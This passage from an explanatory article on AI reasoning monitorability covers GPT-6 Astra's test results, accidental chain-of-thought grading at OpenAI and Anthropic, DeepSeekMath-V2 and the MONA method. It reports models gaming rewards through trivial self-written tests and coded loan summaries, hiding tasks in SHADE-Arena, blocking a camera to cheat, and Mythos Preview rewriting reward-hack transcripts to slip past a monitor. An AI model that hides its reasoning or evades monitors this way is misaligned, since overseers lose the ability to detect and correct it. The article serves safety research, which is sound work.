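A model's architecture also affects how much of its reasoning is visible. A looped Transformer runs the text through some of its layers several times before writing the next token, so it can chain more unseen steps together. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly such a model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the change in Astra only as letting the model think longer before each token. It also reports that three OpenAI safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni of the July 2025 paper, had raised concerns that the company might be giving its models a new ability to conceal their thinking. OpenAI says the fall in Astra's monitorability has little or nothing to do with the change.

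### GPT-6 Astra and the 60.9% figure

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. According to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the company used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether the model could control its chain of thought. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking modified it as instructed only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and Astra 60.9%.

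Astra's score of 60.9% measures what the model can do when told to, not how often it hides its reasoning. The system card accordingly lists controllability under adversarial conditions, separately from its tests of monitorability under ordinary ones. If a model tries to hide something in a share a of its tasks and succeeds in a share b of those, the hidden share of all tasks is a × b. If the controllability scores were good estimates of b, moving from Sol to Astra would raise the hidden share from 0.16% to 0.61% for a model that tried to hide something in 1% of tasks, and from 8% to 30% for a model that tried in half of them.

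They may not be good estimates of b either. Following an instruction about how the reasoning should look is probably easier than carrying out a complicated plan without revealing any of it in the written reasoning. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The proxy can also fail in the other direction. The models that Yan and Hewitt trained left out what mattered without being told to, and a model could do that with no control over its reasoning.

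Astra also did worse when OpenAI tested its monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, and significantly lower scores than Sol at most output lengths. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less when testers told it that they were monitoring its chain of thought. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens. Telling the model to evade the monitor lowered its monitorability further.

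In its safety overview, OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It has seen no sign of steganography, meaning reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from working memory, but it is less reassuring if each generation of models can do more tasks with little written reasoning, as the perplexity results suggest. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts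 at sabotage.

### Do the findings conflict?

| | Xiong and colleagues | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5 and 4 billion parameters | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
| What varied | data, length and difficulty in answer-only RL | pretraining, architecture, RL, model-generated data |
| What they measured | what a monitor can tell from the reasoning | ability to alter reasoning, or do without it |
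| Effect of RL | early gains that mostly stall | can raise controllability |

The two results on RL are compatible, because a model can reveal more of its reasoning by default and also become better at withholding it when instructed. Instruction-following data might produce both effects. It raised monitorability in the small models, and a model that follows instructions more reliably could also be expected to follow instructions about its own reasoning.

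Apart from the sandbagging test, the tasks Xiong and colleagues used also gave the models little reason to conceal anything. In the terms used above, a was close to zero, so a rise in b would barely have changed their scores. The scores mostly measured how much the models left out from habit, and answer-only RL reduced these omissions for a while.

It is harder to say how much of Astra's decline comes from RL, because Astra differs from Sol in more than one respect. Better pretraining could have lowered monitorability even if OpenAI had left the reasoning ungraded. Inc. Russia cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a relatively small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation. The cost of that computation gives a company serving millions of requests a reason to choose short reasoning, whether or not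 its training penalises length.

Measuring a single model at successive stages of training would separate these causes better than comparing finished models. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Scores from the same base model before and after RL would show how much of the loss in monitorability a different reward could have prevented.

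## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had accidentally graded some of their models' reasoning during RL. The mistake is easy to make. When no program can check an answer, the developer often has a second language model, called a grader, read a transcript of the attempt and score it. The transcript includes the reasoning unless someone removes it. A large training run combines tasks from many sources, so one badly built task is enough to cause some of the reasoning to be graded.

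In its 2025 experiment, OpenAI applied the penalty on purpose and throughout training. The accidental grading put weaker pressure on a small share of attempts, but it happened in far larger training runs and to models that people later used.

### OpenAI's case that the grading did little harm

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when reasoning reaches a grader, and used it to check past training runs. OpenAI found that graders had received the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. The company published its findings in May 2026 and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

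Before publishing its post, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, and OpenAI revised the post to answer the reviewers' main criticisms.

OpenAI's first argument is that a grader that could read the reasoning agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If seeing the reasoning barely changed the scores, training gave the model little incentive to change its reasoning.

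The second argument relies on the monitorability score described earlier, which combines how many real cases a monitor catches with how many innocent ones it clears. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Two months before the disclosure, GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored lower overall than its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) attributes much of the drop to false alarms in two tests, one on health questions and one on advice that draws on a stored memory about the user. In both, the model openly discussed a hint in its reasoning and the monitor noticed. The tests counted this as the monitor's error because the hint had not changed the answer in the way they were designed to detect.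 These false alarms reflect a fault in the tests and are weak evidence about the model.

That explanation doesn't cover a third test, which gives the model impossible tasks. The monitor missed somewhat more of the real cases in this test, as we would expect if reasoning had been suppressed. However, the test compares two finished models that differ in many ways, so it is weaker evidence about the accident than scores taken during the affected training. The model had also gained almost no ability to alter its reasoning on request. When its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, it followed such instructions 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

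### A thought too rare to show up in the scores

Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying these models that news of the accidental grading would have caused by itself. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect. The remaining worry is about effects too small or too specific for either test to detect.

The comparison of graders is fairly imprecise. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, the comparison could easily miss another 1% of scores that changed because of access to the reasoning. Redwood suggests a more precise measure that averages each kind of grader's scores over several prompts and divides the difference by the normal spread of the reward.

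In Redwood's main example, the model mentions that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those attempts. The model learns to stop mentioning it. The graders still agree in 99.9% of cases, and the monitorability score stays the same because the rest of the reasoning hasn't changed. OpenAI staff told the reviewers that they thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The staff may have read enough transcripts to know that no such remarks occurred.

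The penalised attempts make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the run, or 15 in every million. (The review prints a figure ten times higher.) This looks negligible, but the effect depends on how many penalised remarks there are, and a share doesn't tell us that. In basic policy gradient, each penalised remark lowers the log-odds of another by roughly a fixed amount a, the learning rate times the size of the penalty. While the remarks are rare, each penalty therefore cuts their frequency p by a fraction a. A share p of the graded attempts contains one, so p falls on average by a·p² per graded attempt. Adding up these changes gives

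p = p₀ / (1 + a·M)

where p₀ is the original frequency and M is the number of remarks that the graded attempts would have contained at that frequency. The table sets a to 0.001, which is an invented value.

| Attempts in the whole run | With graded reasoning (1.5%) | Remarks at the original rate, M | Frequency after training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,000 | 15 | 99% |
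| 100 million | 1.5 million | 1,500 | 40% |
| 1 billion | 15 million | 15,000 | 6% |

The two percentages are the same in every row, but the remarks survive in the first row and almost disappear in the last. In a real network, a penalty on one remark also affects similar ones, and other updates may push the opposite way. The calculation still shows why the size of the run matters. OpenAI has not disclosed the size because it is commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls it the most important fact missing from the post.

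Redwood roughly guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that would be a billion attempts, as in the last row. The reviewers argue that even the tiny penalised fraction could then be more RL than almost any published study of damaged monitorability has used. Correcting the multiplication weakens this argument, because the penalised attempts would come to 150 million tokens, about as many as in an academic run with 200 updates on 512 attempts of 1,500 tokens each. That is still a substantial amount of training if the grader marked down all of those attempts for the same thought.

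A grader might also be slightly swayed by the reasoning in general, for instance changing its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. In the simplest theory, if its scores depend on the reasoning one ten-thousandth as strongly as they could, changing the reasoning by the same amount takes ten thousand times as many attempts. Redwood considers this general influence less worrying, because a broad change large enough to be dangerous would probably lower the monitorability score.

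### Grading the reasoning on purpose

OpenAI also ran several experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. It deliberately rewarded properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, but the amounts of RL it tried were not enough to cause the changes it looked for. All but one of the experiments graded more samples than OpenAI had accidentally graded for any released model.

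Redwood Research finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but points out that training may change other properties at very different speeds. It would like to see the experiments repeated with a property closer to a rare mention of misaligned goals.

The results also offer some reassurance about rare thoughts. A trait like confidence can vary in nearly every transcript, so a given number of graded samples gives training far more chances to change it than to change a remark that appears once in a thousand transcripts. If training had little effect on confidence despite those chances, it would suppress the rare remark only if the penalty were much stronger or the remark much easier to drop. The remark might well be easier to drop, because a model can leave out a stray comment about its goals without solving the task any differently, whereas confidence may be tied to how the model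 decides what to try next.

### What the rare case would cost

Even if OpenAI's models had learned to leave out such remarks, a monitor would probably still work in deployment. Redwood Research expects that a model attempting something damaging would still reveal it in its reasoning about as often as before. Researchers would lose evidence earlier, when they are trying to find out whether a model has bad goals at all. A remark about wanting power is valuable evidence even if the model never acts on it, and the model could still misbehave in subtle ways that its reasoning doesn't mention. Later models trained on its outputs might also inherit the problem.

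Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the grading suppressed such remarks at about 3%. How reassuring that is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewers found the post very reasonable if they assumed that the undisclosed details supported it, but unconvincing if they assumed that OpenAI had chosen its evidence to make the models look safe. They also suspect that inheritance from older models and spillover from graded answers do more damage than this small amount of direct grading, and they warn against focusing too much on the accident.

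### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic's first known case involved Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, whose reasoning had been exposed to the training signal. The exposure seems to have come from confusion about the company's priorities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would undermine people's work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked that assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether training might make the reasoning harder to monitor.

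In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The next model, Opus 4.6, had two errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the first, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

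The second error was larger and also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reported that the company had let the code that calculates rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

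Showing a model's reasoning to a grading program doesn't always put pressure on that reasoning, because the program may ignore it. But in some of the affected tasks, the reward came from a preference model, which rates how good a response seems and could have penalized the reasoning.

By August, Anthropic had found leaks in more models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and describes them as lower bounds. They count only the leaked episodes that Anthropic later trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is below the earlier 8%. The last column shows the calculated chance of finding at least one leak by reading 100 randomly chosen episodes.

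| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of leakage, only to find more.

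### How hard were the leaks to catch?

Redwood Research argued in the spring that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error, if the reader knew that the inputs shouldn't include reasoning. It estimated that someone could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours' work. It also estimated that a couple of person-weeks would be enough to build a reasonably reliable process for checking new tasks, which would have protected Mythos Preview.

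The August figures partly support this. A check of 100 episodes would almost certainly have caught the leak in Mythos Preview, but by then Anthropic would already have been training the model. In Opus 4.6, where an early warning would have been most useful, the same check would have missed the leak about four times out of five. Redwood had assumed the 8% applied to Opus 4.6 too.

A better check is to take a finished attempt, change only its reasoning and calculate the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning has leaked into the grading. A program can run this test on thousands of attempts. According to the investor news feed Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes. At that rate, someone would have to read about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding a leak.

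Redwood's broader complaint is that a company unable to reliably carry out an instruction as simple as hiding the reasoning may make similar mistakes when the models are more dangerous and AI systems do more of the development. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood guesses that many groups were building tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the reasoning. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI made its own disclosure soon afterwards.

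### Did the leaks affect Mythos Preview?

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets. One sign came from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a hidden one to complete without attracting attention. In attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview completed the hidden task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

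By August, Anthropic's view was firmer and more negative. According to Mowshowitz, the company believes the leaks substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, as shown by SHADE-Arena, but sees no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. Both can be true because a model can leave out information without misrepresenting the steps it does write down.

The accidental grading may not have caused the SHADE-Arena result, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6. A more capable model might keep secrets better even if nobody had graded its reasoning. Repeating the training without the leak, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, would distinguish between the two explanations but would be expensive for a model of this size.

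The error affected only some kinds of task, which may allow an easier test. A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether the model controls its reasoning differently in software engineering, where the leak did not occur, than in the three affected areas. Much better control in the affected areas would suggest that the leak was the cause. Similar control in all areas would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned on office tasks can spread to programming.

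OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about their accidents, but the accidents also differed in scale. The leak in Mythos Preview affected at least three times as large a share of training as the leak in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Neither company has published the number of attempts affected.

### Two companies that rely on reasoning to different degrees

OpenAI treats readable reasoning as a safety layer to measure and preserve. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports results from 13 monitorability tests, and OpenAI has since added full results to the system cards of older models, back to o3. The automatic search for graded reasoning supports this policy, because a company can't follow a rule against training on reasoning if it doesn't know when its training breaks that rule.

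Anthropic places less weight on reasoning in its safety case. In its April report, it says that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to tell whether it is attempting something harmful, because models often leave out important information. The company relies on the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview needs many dependent steps to work something out, those steps will appear in its text in a form people can read.

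Anthropic tested whether a model was hiding information in the exact wording of its reasoning. It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems equally well, so it wasn't using the wording that way. Anthropic also found that recent models gain a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", which allows extra computation in parallel but not a long chain of dependent steps.

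Accidental grading threatens this weaker claim less than ordinary monitoring, since it is expected by Redwood Research to change mostly what a model writes from habit, rather than what it needs to write. Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring, so keeping the reasoning monitorable was not a top priority for the company, and Redwood doesn't consider the leaks typical of Anthropic's safety work.

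In the August report, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, and does not mention the leaked reasoning as a reason.

### Pressure that Anthropic knew about

Some of the pressure on Claude's reasoning came from deliberate choices. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had the model imitate transcripts from earlier models, after removing some with filters that could read the reasoning. Like a penalty on stated intentions, such a filter can favour transcripts in which the model misbehaves without saying so. Those earlier models had learned from still older ones, some of which had been rewarded for keeping harmful content out of their reasoning.

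A researcher at Redwood guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading of the reasoning is not the main cause. He suspects that training on Claude's answers also changes its reasoning, because Claude doesn't separate the two sharply and sometimes reasons in the answer itself. If he is right, preventing all accidental grading would still leave most of the problem.

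Anthropic has rules to limit the indirect pressure from acting on what its monitors find. It doesn't use its training monitors as a reward. When a monitor reveals a serious problem, staff look for the cause and build a small, fixed test that reproduces the problem. They then use that test and a different kind of training data to develop a fix, without using the original monitors.

An experiment with Mythos Preview shows why this separation is useful. Anthropic asked the model to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt and no feedback, it never brought a hack below the threshold for a serious alert. When it could read the monitor's comments and make up to 50 edits, it succeeded with about 40% of the hacks. Training against the monitor would give a model much more feedback than it had in this experiment.

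### Developers that publish their models' weights

Several companies that release their models for anyone to download grade reasoning deliberately, or don't say whether they do. Besides rewarding R1's reasoning, as described earlier, DeepSeek removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code from the data it trained the model to imitate. For Qwen3 in 2025, Alibaba similarly discarded reasoning that appeared to be guesswork or that contradicted the final answer. These filters make the reasoning easier to read, but they could also remove signs of real confusion.

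MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained its M1 model heavily against a reward model that had access to its reasoning. The reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and M1 learned to exploit this by writing more. MiniMax watched for the problem during training and recalibrated the reward model each time it appeared. Moonshot, by contrast, penalised length so strongly when training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning rarely exceeds a paragraph.

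Public descriptions often don't make clear whether the reward models could see a model's reasoning in the later stages of training, when it learns to satisfy people's preferences. Those of Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron are examples. Zhipu's account of GLM-4.5 also leaves unclear how much pressure training put on the reasoning. The company trained separate models for reasoning, conversation and work as an agent, then combined them into one, so the finished model's reasoning may have been shaped differently depending on the task. A test on mathematics problems might therefore be poor evidence of how readable the model's reasoning is when it uses tools.

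## Grading a finished proof or an action instead of the private reasoning

In the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, graders read reasoning that the developers had meant to keep from them. A developer can deliberately grade a model's steps closely without grading its private reasoning, if the model submits other steps, such as the lines of a proof or the actions of an agent. Mathematical proofs suit this best, because a reader can check a proof line by line without knowing how the writer found it. An agent's actions are harder to judge, because an action that looks sensible may set up cheating several steps later.

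### How DeepSeek graded proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so the researchers trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap gets 0.

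To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing flaws that didn't exist. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the flaws in an analysis are real and justify the verdict. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. Because the ratings were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, some of the gain may come from analyses that get higher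 ratings without being better.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers began running the verifier many times on each proof and using the meta-verifier to discard false alarms. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses gave it, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

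Repeated checks work well when the verifier's misses are random. If one analysis has only a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it about 4% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. The proof-writing model started from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same flaws.

### A reward for admitting that a proof fails

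When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call its work correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well. For a correctly formatted response, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the model's analysis. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

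| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that fails to prove a theorem still earns 0.24 for admitting it, and nothing for claiming success. The formula is less effective at getting the model to report uncertainty. Suppose the model expects a 60% chance that the verifier will give its proof a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0. Leaving m aside, claiming 1 earns 60% of the self-assessment reward on average, while claiming 0.5 earns 50%. If the formula squared the difference between the claimed score and the verifier's score, claiming 0.5 would earn 75% and be the better choice.

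The formula also measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the model finds a small flaw that the verifier missed, reporting it lowers the reward by 0.12, even when the meta-verifier accepts that the flaw is real. Training therefore discourages the model from reporting errors that the verifier can't detect.

### Whether DeepSeek scored the private reasoning

The model reasons before it writes its final response. Its instructions are to find and fix flaws first, then present a solution followed by an evaluation. Every term in the reward refers to those two parts of the final response. The paper describes no reward for the correctness, style or length of the earlier reasoning, but it doesn't state that this reasoning is exempt. DeepSeek had rewarded R1's reasoning for staying in one language, so an unreported reward of that kind can't be fully ruled out here.

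Grading the response still affects the private reasoning, as DeepSeek intended. A good way for the model to earn a high reward is to find and fix flaws before submitting the proof, so training should encourage more checking in private. But when the verifier misses a flaw, reasoning that never mentions it makes it easier for the model to claim a perfect score, so training would favour leaving it out. Shao and colleagues evaluated the proofs but not how informative the private reasoning remained.

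The proofs were strong for late 2025. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

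### Approving an action before its results are known

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. An agent's plan unfolds over many actions, and in ordinary RL each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that link. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the credit for an action at step t is

r_t + a_t

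where r_t is the immediate reward and a_t is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, makes this estimate without seeing how the task turns out. If an action prepares a cheat that later succeeds, it earns nothing extra. Training therefore has no reason to favour the preparation unless the overseer already approves of it, and the overseer doesn't have to recognise the cheat for this to work.

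The overseer may judge a step by predicting its results, but not by observing them. This rule excludes step labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on how often continuations from a step succeed.

### Trivial tests and coded loan summaries

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose varied and trivial tests are equally correct and both earn 0.1, and the model's code passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL then credits the test-writing step with a total of 0.7 for varied tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, while MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases.

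After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

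The model trained with ordinary RL earned a reward above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then base its decision on the tone. Switching only the nationalities sharply reduced its reward. The MONA model earned about 0.4, and the switch made no difference.

In both experiments, the two methods used the same scores for each step, so step-level scoring alone did not prevent the cheating. In the discussion of *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, one of the researchers says the paper mainly focuses on not passing rewards backwards in time. A developer can score every step and still pass those scores back, as happened in the runs with summed PRM scores.

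In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in the tone. *MONA Three Month Later*, the group's follow-up, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model unlikely to mention nationality, so it learned the coded strategy first during RL. A developer who trains a model not to talk about deception, and later rewards deception by mistake, might get hidden reasoning in the same way without penalising the reasoning.

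### How MONA can fail and what it costs

The safety of MONA depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the coded nationality and predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

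MONA also doesn't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. In the coding experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers. Many of the cheats that OpenAI found in 2025 were about as simple. A developer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and the model still has an incentive to make a single action look better than it is.

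The method can also reduce performance, because a real overseer will fail to understand some good actions and reject them. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, and MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA would find the best possible strategy if the approval came from a perfect judge of future value, and would do at least as well as an expert if it came from that expert's estimates. In January 2025, the researchers thought the loss of performance outweighed the benefit for current systems, and recommended monitoring for reward hacking first.

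The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures taken from data DeepMind had released. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary RL, while with MONA it behaved as intended in 99.9% and never cheated.

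DeepMind had calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced this calculation with trained classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the cheat. The best run again had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has few chances to cheat. Heath's run was also much shorter, with 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original. And a classifier needs examples of the cheat to learn to recognise it, which gives up MONA's main advantage.

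In both of DeepMind's experiments with language models, the monitor could read everything the model wrote, so neither included private reasoning. If a model reasoned privately before each action and submitted only the action for approval, a monitor could read the reasoning for signs of cheating within a single step, a kind of cheating that MONA doesn't address.

### One model to reason and another to write

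All these designs face the objection that pressure on the output leaks into the reasoning, because the same weights produce both and the model reads its reasoning before it answers. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for admitting in its output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. Rohin Shah cautioned that the cheat needed little or no reasoning and that the model was trained on a single task. *Learned Chain of Thought Obfuscation Generalises* reports that the effect can spread to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

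One remedy is to use two models. A "mind" reasons without being graded on how its text looks, and a "face" reads that reasoning and writes the answer that users and graders see. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo. The split goes further than OpenAI's proposal to have a separate model tidy the reasoning for users, because the face also writes the answer.

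The developer has to keep two sets of weights in memory, and the face has to process the mind's reasoning before it can start writing. Running both models throughout would at most double the computation if they were the same size, and a smaller face would add less. The division also creates a new risk if the face chooses the tool calls as well as the wording, because it could learn to cheat by itself and the mind's reasoning wouldn't reveal it.

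Separate weights don't remove the second source of leakage, because the mind still loses reward if its openness leads the face to admit a shortcut. The developer can prevent this by giving the two parts different rewards. Let T be the reward for completing the task and P the reward, often negative, for how the answer looks. Ordinary training multiplies the whole update by T + P. The alternative is

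T × ∇log p(z | x) + (T + P) × ∇log p(y | x, z)

so the reasoning z gets credit only for the task, and the answer y gets credit for both. In the earlier example of a model that always took a shortcut, the share of open reasoning would then stay at 50% instead of falling to 11%, because open and silent attempts complete the task equally often.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, the paper on this work, tests remedies for both kinds of leakage. According to the researchers' post about it, the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, and task performance was at least comparable to that of ordinary training. The remedies require the developer to know which part of a reward concerns appearances. The developer can tell if a program runs tests and a separate judge scores tone, but not if a person gives the answer one overall rating.

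### Grading only part of the reasoning

A developer could also divide the chain of thought into two sections. The model would explore a problem in an ungraded section and then set out the steps of its solution in a graded one, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 follows private reasoning with a proof. The developer could score the graded section for validity, and a monitor could still read the ungraded one. For an agent, the graded section might be a short justification of the next action. Farquhar and colleagues allow for such explanations in MONA but warn that they can make single-step cheating more likely, presumably because a persuasive justification can win approval for a bad action.

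The score for the graded section would have to be excluded from the credit for the ungraded one, as in the formula above. Otherwise the model would learn to explore in whatever way led to steps that looked valid. Even with the score excluded, leakage through shared weights would remain a problem. A reader of *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* suggested using separate vocabularies for reasoning and output, and the same could be done for the two sections. This might reduce the leakage, but the sections would still share most of the network.

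The loan experiment is close to a test of partial grading, because the monitor scored the summary and a separate reward scored the decision that followed. With ordinary RL, the decision's reward also trained the summary, and the model filled the summary with coded information. With MONA, the same monitor scored the summary but the decision's reward did not train it, and the coded information did not appear.

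## Rewarding reasoning for what it reveals about the answer

Developers who grade only a model's proofs or actions are trying to avoid scoring its private reasoning. A few researchers have instead tried scoring that reasoning so that readers can learn more from it about what the model will do.

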